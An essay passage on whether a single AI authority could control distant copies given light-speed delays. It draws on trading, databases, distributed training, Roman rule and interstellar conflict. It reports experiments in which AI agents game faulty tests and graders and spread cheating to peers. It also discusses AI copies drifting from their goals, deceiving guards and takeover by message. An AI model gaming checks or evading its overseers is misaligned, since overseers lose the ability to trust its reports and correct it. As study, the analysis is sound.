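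Wissner-Gross and Freer also modelled a long chain of trading centres, each adjusting its price towards the average of its neighbours' prices. Slow changes spread along the chain, but rapid ones died out before they reached the next centre. Each centre would have its own short-term fluctuations, while its long-term price stayed in line with the others.

In practice, traders have placed their servers near the exchanges rather than at sites in the ocean. *Transmission of market orders through communication line with relativistic delay* reports that leading Wall Street firms have moved their servers ever closer to the main trading hubs.

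### Races that last microseconds

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. Both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices normally move together, but their changes over a single millisecond are uncorrelated. If the Chicago price rises, a fast trader can buy the fund in New York before its price catches up.

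The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. Light takes 3.8 milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York, so the 2011 median was less than twice the minimum possible delay. *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (2022) notes that about 89% of the opportunities began with a price change in Chicago, so New York prices mostly followed Chicago prices after a brief delay.

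Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured the races directly. Ordinary market data leave out the traders who arrive too late, so the researchers obtained about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those from failed attempts. The messages covered 350 companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to act on the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first.

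Shares in the 100 largest companies each had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median gap was 46 microseconds. Light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres in 5 to 10 microseconds, so a trader a few kilometres further away would lose many races. The races for each share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume.

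Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six firms won 82%. The same six also accounted for 87% of the losses, so slower firms were hardly competing. Delay concentrated this kind of trading in a few places and a few firms instead of producing a different kind of trader in each city. But no firm took over completely, and the most successful won 21% of the races.

The exchange's rules contributed to this, because it processes orders one at a time and a trader who arrives a microsecond early can take the whole profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose instead holding an auction every tenth of a second and treating all the orders in each batch as simultaneous. If news arrives at a random moment, being 10 microseconds faster then helps only if an auction closes during those 10 microseconds, a chance of one in 10,000.

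London's traders are separate minds with competing goals, but they all accept the order in which one exchange processes their messages. The exchange is too slow to supervise each race between traders, but it could make most of these races pointless by changing its rules.

### Do faster machines behave alike?

Speed might also reduce variety among machines. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argue that markets behave differently once trading is too fast for people to intervene. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that their king is in checkmate.

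An earlier version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a pattern familiar from slower markets, but the pattern no longer held when shorter events were included.

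Johnson and colleagues explain this with a model in which each trader looks for patterns in the last *m* price movements. The model allows 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. A program that has to act extremely quickly cannot use a long memory, so its *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so a thousand traders would average about 63 per strategy. With *m* = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, more than two for every trader.

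When many traders use one strategy, they buy or sell together and the price jumps. Quadrupling the number of traders quadruples the typical price swing in a crowded market, but only about doubles it in an uncrowded one. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson compares such a crowd to a "cyber mob". In the model, adding traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones reduced the jumps to about a tenth of their size.

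The price data do not show which strategies the machines used, so other explanations are possible. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* that liquidity, meaning how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, plays a dominant role. If few people are offering to buy a share, a single large sale can make its price collapse even if every trader has a different strategy.

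Johnson's model also concerns simple programs that must give up memory to run faster. An AI that ran faster without becoming simpler would not have to behave more like its rivals.

### Why distant computers have to wait for each other

Suppose two data centres can both sell the last seat on a flight, and a customer requests it from each at the same moment. Neither centre has a record of the other's request until a signal arrives. If both confirm the sale before then, they will sell the seat twice, so at least one has to wait for the other's signal.

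Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* that a database can complete only about 13 conflicting operations per second if each has to wait about 75 milliseconds, their worst case on Earth. With real network delays, the limit was 12 per second between Virginia and Oregon and slightly over two per second among eight Amazon sites around the world. A database on one machine can complete tens or hundreds of thousands per second.

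The limit applies only when operations affect the same record and have to happen one after another, so a worldwide airline can sell seats on thousands of different flights at once.

Better methods can shorten the wait by sending fewer messages, but they can't remove it. *MDCC* (2012) describes a database that usually needs only one round trip between distant sites to confirm a change. Across five Amazon data centres, this cut the average delay to 234 milliseconds, half that of a standard method.

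If the connection breaks, the wait has no limit. The computer scientist Eric Brewer's CAP theorem concerns three properties that designers would like a system to have:

- consistency, meaning that every site answers as if there were one up-to-date copy of the data
- availability, meaning that every site keeps answering
- partition tolerance, meaning that the system keeps working when the network splits

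No system can guarantee all three in general. A site that loses contact with the others must either refuse some requests or risk giving answers that conflict with theirs. A site that thinks very fast would face a similar choice even with a working connection, because it might have to act before a reply could arrive.

### Which decisions need no agreement?

Some tasks don't require this choice. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains the CALM theorem, which identifies these tasks. A program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them.

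For example, two programs are stuck if each is waiting for the other to finish. A computer that finds such a loop can report it immediately, because no later message from another machine can make the loop disappear. But a computer in Oregon that finds nothing using a file has to check with every other machine before deleting it, because one in Virginia may be using it.

Designers can often rearrange a task so that most of it is monotonic. Online shops, for example, let several servers record what a customer adds to a shopping cart. If the lists differ, the servers combine them. They can record removed items in a second list, which also only grows. The servers need to coordinate only at checkout, when they must be sure they have received every change.

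*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with more than one acceptable outcome. Commitments in these tasks, meaning decisions that permanently rule something out, require coordination. Suppose three voters choose between two candidates. If the first two vote for the same candidate, an official can announce the winner without waiting for the third. If they split, the official can safely announce that nobody has won yet. But closing the polls then would be a commitment, because it would rule out a result that the last vote could still produce.

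An authority spread over a large distance could therefore share discoveries and collect reports without making anyone wait, but it would have to wait when choosing a leader or allocating something that only one place can have. Shared goals would not remove this delay, because two copies of an AI that wanted exactly the same thing could still sell the same seat twice if neither waited to hear from the other.

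### Two sites 10,000 kilometres apart

Suppose a bank keeps copies of an account at two sites 10,000 kilometres apart. A signal between them takes at least 33 milliseconds, or 50 milliseconds in optical fibre, so a round trip over fibre takes 100 milliseconds.

The account contains £100, and the bank does not allow overdrafts. If each site approved an £80 withdrawal at the same moment, the account would be £60 overdrawn. The bank can avoid this by letting each site approve up to £50 in withdrawals on its own. A site that needs more has to request part of the other site's share.

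| Request | Does the site have to ask? | Minimum wait over fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit £20 | No | None |
| Withdraw £30 | No | None |
| Withdraw £80 | Yes | 100 milliseconds |
| Close the account | Yes | 100 milliseconds |

If every withdrawal needed approval from the other site before the next could begin, the account could handle only ten per second. With the £50 shares, the sites could approve small withdrawals as fast as their own computers allowed until one share ran out. If the cable broke, both sites could still accept deposits and pay out their remaining shares, but neither could safely pay £80.

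At a million-fold speed-up, the wait would be 28 subjective hours, which is slow for a cash withdrawal but tolerable for deciding who owns a building.

Real databases can enforce many of their rules without making servers wait for each other. Bailis and colleagues found that a database could enforce ten of the 12 rules in a standard test, which imitates a wholesale company's orders, without coordination. Their prototype processed more than 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best result.

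Another option is to act first and repair mistakes later. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of a shop that sells an item it has run out of, then sends the customer an apology and a coupon. This approach doesn't work for actions that nobody can reverse.

### Training one AI model in several places

Disagreement between computers does less harm in AI training than in keeping a bank account. A neural network learns in many small steps that adjust its parameters to reduce its errors. The chips training it normally combine their results after every step, but a correction based on slightly old parameters usually still helps, and later steps can fix any errors it introduces. Hellerstein and Alvaro mention an earlier method called Hogwild!, in which processors made their corrections without coordinating. Its inventors proved that it would reach an optimum under the same conditions as a synchronized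 version.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea to groups of chips with poor connections between them. Each group trains its own complete copy of the model on different data for many steps. The method then averages the changes in the groups' parameters, uses that average to update the shared model, and has every group resume training from the updated version.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 1.10 and 1.06. The average change is 0.08, so simple averaging would give 1.08. DiLoCo also uses the changes from earlier rounds, and moves the parameter further if those changes were in the same direction. In a test with eight groups, the model did as well as one trained with constant synchronization, although the groups communicated 500 times less.

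Two later versions deal with the remaining delays. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model's parameters into parts and exchanges them at different times, which avoids bursts of data. The sites also keep training while the data travel. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, notes that short delays of this kind have little effect on the model's quality. But with Streaming DiLoCo, faster sites still had to wait for the slowest one.

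Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. Each site trains at its own speed, and a central program called a syncer combines the updates once enough sites have reported. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data and leaves out sites that report too late. The Google team describes this as a choice under the CAP theorem. The system gives up identical parameters across sites at every moment so that training can continue when some sites fail.

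The benefit is largest for very large systems. If 2.4 million chips each fail once a year on average, one fails about every 13 seconds. In a simulation of this system, a single synchronized group spent only 40% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into 16 groups raised this to 86%. The simulation covered millions of chips, but the team's physical experiments used only thousands. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones on tests of text and images.

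*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Decoupled DiLoCo trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than synchronized training and matched the quality of training in a single data centre.

Bandwidth matters far more than light delay at these distances. At two bytes per parameter, a complete copy of that model takes 38 seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second, while a signal can cross the United States through fibre in about 20 milliseconds.

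With enough bandwidth, the sites could be much further apart. Suppose each training step takes one second and the sites exchange updates every 500 steps. If one site were on the Moon and training stopped for each exchange, the 2.6-second round trip would add only about 0.5% to the training time. If the site were on Mars at its closest to Earth, the round trip would take about six minutes and add roughly 70%. The sites could avoid most of that added time by training while they waited, but nobody has shown that a model would learn as well with such long delays.

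Each site trains separately for hundreds of steps at a time, so the sites do not form one mind during training. Copies of the finished model do not need to form one mind either, because a copy in Oregon can answer a question without contacting the copy in Virginia.

The method is better evidence that distant copies can keep one set of goals. Each exchange replaces part of a site's model with the shared version, so differences between the copies have little time to build up. But the tests measured how well the models performed, not whether the copies had the same goals. All the sites also worked for one developer.

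The computers need not have one owner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that different countries could contribute computers without sending their sensitive data to a central facility. Several independent authorities could then maintain a single model for as long as they wanted to cooperate. The syncer sends updates, but nothing in the method forces a site to accept them. A site that stopped accepting them would still have a working copy of the model, which its owner could train towards different goals.

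## Could one agent govern places it cannot reach in time?

A site can stop accepting the centre's updates, but it has no reason to if it wants the same things as the centre. An agent could therefore deal with delay by sending out copies of itself, with plans for the situations it expects them to meet, so that each copy could serve the agent's purposes without consulting it. How long this would last depends on whether the copies keep the same goals, and on what the centre can do about a copy whose goals change.

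### Copies that work as a team

In a 1972 book, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner worked out how people with the same goals should act when they cannot share everything they know. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The members choose their rules together, in advance, to get the best result on average.

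Suppose two copies of an AI run mines on separate asteroids, too far apart to exchange messages before each day's shipment. A factory needs one load of metal a day, so the first load is worth 5 and a second is worth nothing. Digging costs either 1 or 3 at each mine, with equal probability, and each copy knows only its own cost.

| Rule | Average value delivered | Average cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
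| One mine always ships | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Each mine ships only when digging is cheap | 3.75 | 1 | 2.75 |
| The copies consult, and the cheaper mine ships | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If the copies cannot talk, their best rule is the first one, which ignores what both of them know about costs. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) describes the same trade-off in firms, where a plan made in advance can coordinate employees without communication but stops them adapting to local conditions. Consulting each other would gain the copies another 0.5 a day, so it makes sense only if they lose less than that by waiting for messages. If the load were worth 3 instead of 5, missing it would matter less, and the second rule would beat the first by 1.25 to 1.

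In *Organization Structure* (2006), the economist Thomas Marschak reviews models of organisations whose members always follow such rules, as selfless team members or "well-programmed robots" would. Dai's firms of loyal AI copies would fit these models. Marschak adds that collecting everyone's information in one place would be wasteful, because much of it would not affect the decision.

### Which decisions can the centre make?

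No plan covers everything, so the centre may still want to make some decisions itself, using reports from each place. The reports will be out of date when they arrive. Suppose a distant settlement's demand for power drifts up and down at random, and the variance of the change (its average squared size) grows by *s*² every hour. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, study the standard mathematical model of this kind of movement. The best estimate of the present value is simply the last value received. If that value is *d* hours old, the average squared error is

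*s*²*d*

The centre's order takes another *d* hours to travel back, so the error has grown to 2*s*²*d* by the time the order arrives. The table uses *s*² = 5 MW² per hour.

| Settlement governed from Earth | Age of the information when the order arrives | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 0.004 | 0.06 megawatts |
| Mars, at its average distance | 25 minutes | 2.1 | 1.4 megawatts |
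| Neptune | 8.3 hours | 42 | 6.5 megawatts |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 370,000 | 610 megawatts |

A local manager knows the settlement's current demand but not what other settlements need. Suppose the centre's wider view would prevent mistakes as costly as a squared error of *B*. The centre then makes better decisions than the local manager if 2*s*²*d* is less than *B*, or

*d* < *B* / (2*s*²)

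If *B* is 10, the limit is one hour. Earth could manage the power supply on Mars but should leave Neptune's to someone there. Earth could manage something at Proxima Centauri only if that thing changed about 37,000 times more slowly than this settlement's demand does. A distant centre can therefore settle slow-changing matters, such as who owns which asteroid, but has to leave fast-changing ones, such as fighting a fire, to whoever is there.

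Faster thought shrinks the area a centre can manage. If the settlement's minds ran and its demand changed a thousand times as fast, the limit would fall from an hour to 3.6 seconds, so Earth could still manage the Moon but not Mars.

Only unpredictable change counts towards *s*². Mars moves two million kilometres a day, but astronomers can calculate its position years ahead. Many quantities tend to return to a normal level, so the error eventually stops growing. The figure for Proxima Centauri assumes that demand can wander without limit, which real demand would not do. Sun and colleagues show that if a channel can carry only a limited number of reports, the sender should wait until the value has moved by a set amount instead of reporting at regular intervals. This reduces the error from infrequent reports, but not the error from their travel time.

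Economists have found similar patterns in models of human organisations. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, finds that the best hierarchies become smaller and more decentralised as their surroundings change faster, and larger and more centralised as their managers work faster. AI could make managers enormously faster, but even if they decided almost instantly, their messages would still take time to travel. Van Zandt also finds that a hierarchy can grow larger if it decentralises, though delay and administrative costs still limit its size.

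Delay does not always make a large organisation worse than a small one. In Van Zandt and Radner's *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, a large organisation relies less on recent news because it needs time to process information. But it shares information and costs, and it can spread its risks and change its decision rules to suit the delay.

The hardest decisions for a distant centre are those that depend on fast-changing conditions and also need coordination between places. *Organizing to adapt and compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) shows that a centralised firm can sometimes adapt better to local conditions than a decentralised one, even if its local managers know more about them and have almost no conflicts of interest. Dessein, Lo and Minami found evidence for this at a large retailer. More volatile local conditions went with more local control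 where its units had little or moderate need to coordinate, but with more central control where that need was great. Unlike a retailer's head office, which can phone its shops, a centre several light-years away would have to rely on plans made in advance, or arrange things so that distant places seldom needed to coordinate.

### Keeping the copies' goals the same

The centre can safely leave fast decisions to local copies only while they share its goals. Storing the goals is the easy part. Suppose a colony keeps several copies of a one-gigabyte file that describes them. Once a year it compares the copies, and wherever a bit differs it restores the majority's version. If each bit has a probability *p* of flipping in a year, the majority of three copies is wrong about a given bit with a probability of roughly

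3*p*²

If *p* is one in a million, an error gets through somewhere in the file about once every 40 years. With seven copies, the chance of any error in a billion years is about one in 3,600. The colony can do this without any message from home, so distance makes no difference.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have studied whether AGI could make values or institutions permanent, which they call "lock-in". Their argument relies partly on error correction of this kind. It is simplest if an AI's goals are separate from the rest of its thinking, so that it can learn without changing them. Current models do not have separate goals that someone could store in a file.

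A colony could instead store complete copies of its original AI and occasionally run one to ask whether the current AI, or a planned successor, still shared its goals. A stored copy does not change while switched off, but it might not understand questions about technology or customs that arose after it was made. Teaching it about them would give it some of the experience that might have changed the current AI. The colony could teach several copies separately and compare their answers. Disagreement would show that something was wrong, though the copies might also all make the same mistake and agree.

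The calculation for the file also assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. A flaw in the comparison software, or a saboteur with access to every copy, could change all seven at once.

### How copies could drift apart

Value drift is a gradual change in the goals of an agent or its copies. It can happen even if no stored file is ever corrupted, because an AI has to learn to be useful. A copy in a colony that often loses supplies to thieves might learn to treat strangers as threats, while a copy in a peaceful colony learns to trust them. At first the copies differ only in their beliefs about strangers. But if each keeps training on its own decisions, a habit that began as a way to protect supplies could become something the AI values for its own sake.

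Colonies will also want to build better AIs, and each successor is a chance for the goals to change. Suppose a colony at Proxima Centauri builds one every six months, and each has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals. The colony will build 17 successors in the time it takes to send a report to Earth and receive a reply. The chance that at least one of them changes the goals is

1 − 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 16%

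A centre could examine every successor AI on its own planet before anyone switched it on. For a centre on Earth to do the same at Proxima Centauri, the colony there would have to wait eight and a half years for each approval, and it would fall behind a colony that didn't wait.

Two copies of an AI can disagree even if neither has changed. Suppose their original instruction was to protect people, and two colonies begin to copy human minds into computers. One colony's AI decides that the copied minds are people, so nobody may delete them. The other decides that they are only records of people. Each AI can show that its goal file matches the original exactly, but the file does not settle the question because whoever wrote it had not thought of it. An authority both colonies recognised could choose one reading, but its answer might arrive after each colony had built a society around its own.

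### Do copies of today's models behave alike?

Experiments on current models show that copies that start out identical can behave very differently depending on their surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to get round a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete honestly. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

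Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copies of one model with the same instructions therefore followed or broke a rule depending largely on what their neighbours did.

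Most of this change in behaviour did not last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Cheating did carry over within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. Handing over to a fresh copy with only the first agent's notes removed most of the difference, leaving 39% compared with 32%. A centre could order its distant copies to restart regularly from their original state, but they would lose much of the local experience that made them useful.

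Models also differ in how easily their surroundings influence them. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. A singleton would presumably choose a model like that for its colonies, though a programming exercise is a much easier test than centuries of isolation.

Vaid's results suggest that late corrections work badly. A warning from an honest agent held cheating to 20%, but the rate was 82% when the system had labelled the cheat as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid varied the labels, not the timing, but a warning from a distant centre would often arrive after a colony had accepted the behaviour as normal.

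Noticing a problem is also not enough to stop it. The technology site tbreak reports that one of a group of Google DeepMind agents writing mathematical proofs found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and false proofs cleared the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they could not stop the cheating because nobody had given them any means of enforcement.

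### How Rome governed distant provinces

The Roman Empire shows how a centre can enforce its rule even when messages travel slowly. Letters from the capital took weeks to reach the outer provinces, and armies took longer. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, notes that Rome therefore left part of its enforcement to local troops and loyal officials, who could punish disobedience almost at once.

Rome also divided decisions roughly as the tracking example suggests. Around AD 110, after a large fire in the city of Nicomedia, Pliny the Younger, who governed a province in what is now northern Turkey, wrote to the emperor Trajan for permission to set up a fire brigade of 150 men. Trajan refused because clubs of that kind had caused political trouble in the province, and told him to provide equipment for property owners to use instead. Trajan could judge the political risk from Rome because it would change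 little while the letters travelled. Decisions about how to fight the fire had to be made locally, because it would have burned out before a letter reached him.

The system's weakness was that troops strong enough to put down a revolt could also start one. In 260, soldiers on the Rhine proclaimed their commander Postumus emperor. He and his successors ruled Gaul and Britain as a separate state until the emperor Aurelian recovered the territory in 274.

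Rome's long survival shows that a single authority can govern despite weeks of delay. Its task was in one respect harder than a singleton's would be, because its commanders had ambitions of their own and faithful copies of an AI would not. But Aurelian could march to Gaul to put down a revolt, while an AI that ruled several stars would wait years to learn of one and at least as long again for its forces to arrive.

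### Rewards and threats between stars

Tegmark considers how a central AI, which he calls a hub, might keep distant civilisations obedient. He expects trade in goods to give them little reason to cooperate, because advanced technology could turn any matter into any product. Information would still be worth sending. The hub could offer answers to hard scientific questions, new technology, help against outside enemies, and a backup of the local AI's mind. In return, the distant civilisations could work on enormous calculations whose results the hub would not need for thousands or millions of years.

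These rewards would be less effective if a civilisation could soon work out the answers for itself. The hub also cannot take back a design it has sent, so it would have to keep discovering things that others wanted.

For threats, Tegmark adapts the Roman method. The hub would post AI guards throughout its territory and make them simple so that they would stay loyal. Each guard would only check whether the local civilisation was obeying the rules, and set off a weapon if it was not. His example is a white dwarf, the remains of a burnt-out star, which explodes if its mass rises above about 1.4 times the Sun's. The hub could place one just below that limit near a civilisation the size of a solar system. If the civilisation missed a monthly payment, the guard would drop enough matter onto the star to make it explode and destroy the whole region.

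Delay does not weaken this threat, because the guard needs no orders. The guard also avoids the problem Rome had with Postumus, because a simple program has no ambitions. But a guard too simple to tell an accident from a revolt might destroy a loyal civilisation that had missed a payment because its transmitter broke. If each guard had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm every year, the civilisation it watched would have only a 37% chance of surviving for a million years. The hub could make its guards more intelligent to reduce mistakes, but they would then be harder to keep loyal.

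A hub that ruled by threatening to destroy distant regions would meet only part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It could deter challenges to its supremacy, but such threats would be a poor way to control how a region's inhabitants divide their territory or what kinds of minds they build. Tegmark thinks that physics allows both cooperation for mutual benefit and rule by threats, and that the outcome will depend on the goals of those involved.

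The guard also checks only what it is programmed to check. A civilisation could meet the hub's demands on time for thousands of years while its goals changed, and use that time to work out how to move the white dwarf or deceive the guard. If it succeeded, the hub would not know it had lost control until the news arrived.

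## Could distant rivals conquer one another?

A hub can place a weapon beside a colony while the colony is still too weak to prevent it. But to attack a rival that settled another star independently, the hub would have to send a weapon across interstellar space, and the rival might move or prepare its defences before the weapon arrived.

### Hitting a target years away

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Sandberg argues that spreading out in space makes people much harder to attack, provided they keep moving. An attacker sees a target where it was when the light left it, and a laser beam fired at the target takes as long to arrive as that light took to reach the attacker. Suppose the target changes its speed by one metre per second just after the light leaves it. The table shows how far the target will be from its predicted position when the beam arrives.

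| Distance to target | Age of the information when the beam arrives | Distance from predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km, in Earth orbit | 7 milliseconds | 7 millimetres |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 metres |
| Mars, at its average distance | 25 minutes | 1.5 km |
| Neptune | 8.3 hours | 30 km |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 270,000 km |

An attacker with enough power could use a wider beam. Sandberg considers a laser powered by a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. The laser could boil away a planet many light years away, because a planet's position is predictable, but it could do little to a spacecraft that might be anywhere in a solar system.

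A habitat at Proxima Centauri could not escape such a laser by changing its speed by one metre per second. It could then be anywhere in a disc 270,000 kilometres in radius, but the Sun's whole output spread over that disc would still deliver 1.7 billion watts per square metre. If the habitat changed its speed by a kilometre per second, the disc would be a thousand times wider, and the same beam spread over it would be only slightly stronger than sunlight near the Earth.

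Planets are also vulnerable to solid projectiles. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. The light from its launch arrives only slightly ahead of it. For a projectile with speed *v* fired from a distance *d*, the defender's warning is at most

*d*/*v* − *d*/*c*

From Proxima Centauri, that is 16 days. A projectile that could steer as it approached would also be harder to dodge, and Sandberg says he has not worked out how good the best possible missile could be.

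Dispersal makes it more likely that some settlements survive an attack and could retaliate, even if strikes usually succeed. If each strike has a 90% chance of destroying its target, an attacker has a 35% chance of destroying all ten of a rival's settlements at once, but only a 0.003% chance of destroying all of a hundred.

### Invading another star

An attacker that wants to take over a rival's territory has to stop when it gets there. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains why this favours the defender. The attacker can use machinery at home to launch its ships, but it cannot rely on similar machinery at the other end to slow them down, so the ships must carry fuel for braking. This makes them heavier and harder to launch.

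*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how much fuel a ship sent to settle another galaxy needs to stop. The same rocket equation applies to an invasion. The table uses the paper's figures for a fusion engine and assumes a target at Proxima Centauri.

| Speed | Launch mass per kilogram delivered | Travel time | Maximum warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 3.3 kg | 42.5 years | 38 years |
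| 50% | 670 kg | 8.5 years | 4.25 years |
| 80% | 450 tonnes | 5.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 99% | 43 billion tonnes | 4.3 years | 16 days |

The attacker must choose between an invasion that uses few resources and one that takes the defender by surprise. Better technology would weaken this trade-off. A ship with an antimatter engine could stop from 99% of light speed with a launch mass of about 107 kilograms per kilogram delivered. Ships might also brake against magnetic fields at their destination, which would need much less fuel.

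The defender can use the warning time to build. If its industry doubled every year, it would grow 19-fold in 4.25 years, while the invasion fleet would stay the size it was at launch.

Travel time also changes the result of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, in which an attack succeeds if it takes less time than the attacker's lead plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. An attack between the Sun and Proxima Centauri would take at least 4.25 years. A lead of a few months might be decisive on Earth, but over this distance it would be enough only if the rival needed about four years to prepare a defence.

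Tegmark, in *Our Next Billion Years*, gives another reason to expect conquest to fail. Europeans conquered much of Africa and the Americas because they had better technology. Two superintelligent civilisations would probably have reached the limits set by physics long before they met, so neither would have that advantage.

This argument is strongest for civilisations that grew up far apart. Two colonies founded from Earth within a few years of each other could meet long before either reached those limits. Civilisations with equal technology may also have unequal resources. If its fusion ships travelled at half the speed of light, a power using the matter of 1,000 stars against a rival with one star could deliver only 1.5 times as much matter as the rival had. At 10% of light speed, it could deliver 300 times as much as the rival had, but the rival would have decades to prepare.

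### Conquest by message

A message travels at the speed of light, needs no fuel to slow down and arrives without warning. Sandberg argues that the more an attacker knows about its target, the less energy it needs. With perfect knowledge, it could send a message that persuaded the target to change sides. He therefore worries more about computer viruses and persuasive ideas than about explosions.

Tegmark expects that when two open-minded civilisations meet, the more persuasive one may spread its goals through the other's territory at the speed of light. Both regions would then share the same goals, but neither would necessarily have authority over the other. He also describes Hans Moravec's idea of "cosmic spam", a broadcast that tricks a young civilisation into building a machine that takes it over. A civilisation can protect itself by refusing to build machines it does not understand.

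### Does distance make war more likely?

Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Torres says in Nautilus that the argument draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory. People on different planets would adapt to local conditions and eventually become separate species, with different values and powerful weapons. No central government could police them over such distances.

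Distance would also make trust difficult. A settlement would know only what its neighbours were doing years earlier, and could not tell whether they had since decided to attack. Each might therefore strike first out of fear, even if none wanted war. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described a similar danger among people with no ruler to keep the peace.

In his reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts that people should take the risk of extreme suffering seriously but calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Sandberg also rejects the conclusion that people should stay on Earth, because he thinks attackers would struggle to hit mobile targets.

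Torres is right that a distant government could not prevent a surprise attack. But fear is a good reason to strike first only if the strike is likely to remove the threat, and a strike against a hundred scattered settlements probably would not. The danger is greater soon after people leave Earth, when a rival might have only two or three settlements, all on planets or moons. AIs might also diverge more slowly than biological species if they could preserve their goals.

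### Why the solar system is different

Sandberg concludes that war is unlikely at some scales but not at others. On Earth and in Earth orbit, distances are so short that light delay gives almost no protection. A missile fired at Mars today would take months to arrive, so its target could move. But this protection comes mainly from slow rockets, and faster rockets would reduce it. Even at Neptune, light delay adds only hours.

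He therefore thinks that several hostile powers would find it hard to share a solar system once travel within it became easy. Powers around different stars would have years of protection, because nothing can travel faster than light. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies apart so quickly that no weapon or message can ever cross between them.

Powers in the solar system would also compete for the Sun's energy. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that if nobody wins control of the Earth, someone could still win control of the Sun by building a Dyson swarm first. A rival could put its own collectors closer to the Sun and shade those behind them, so sharing the light might require an agreement.

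A small head start could determine who gets most of the material. Like a leading AI project, the first builder would stay ahead of an equally fast rival by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*), where *L* is its lead and *T* is the doubling time. When the material runs out, that ratio becomes a permanent division of territory. With a one-year lead, the leader ends up with 67% if industry doubles every year and 99.98% if it doubles every month.

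In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. In a simple model, it could if it started a few doubling times before the others. But as one reader of the EA Forum post pointed out, every power able to build a swarm would know how much it would lose by waiting a year, so the gaps between their starts might be short. Another reader doubted that anyone could keep such a large project secret.

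### Controlling who leaves

Delay between stars protects independent powers only if they manage to leave Earth. If one power controlled every launch and sent copies of itself to all the nearby stars, a later rival would find defenders at each of them. The travel times and fuel requirements that would have protected independent settlements would then protect the singleton's territory, although its copies might not stay obedient.

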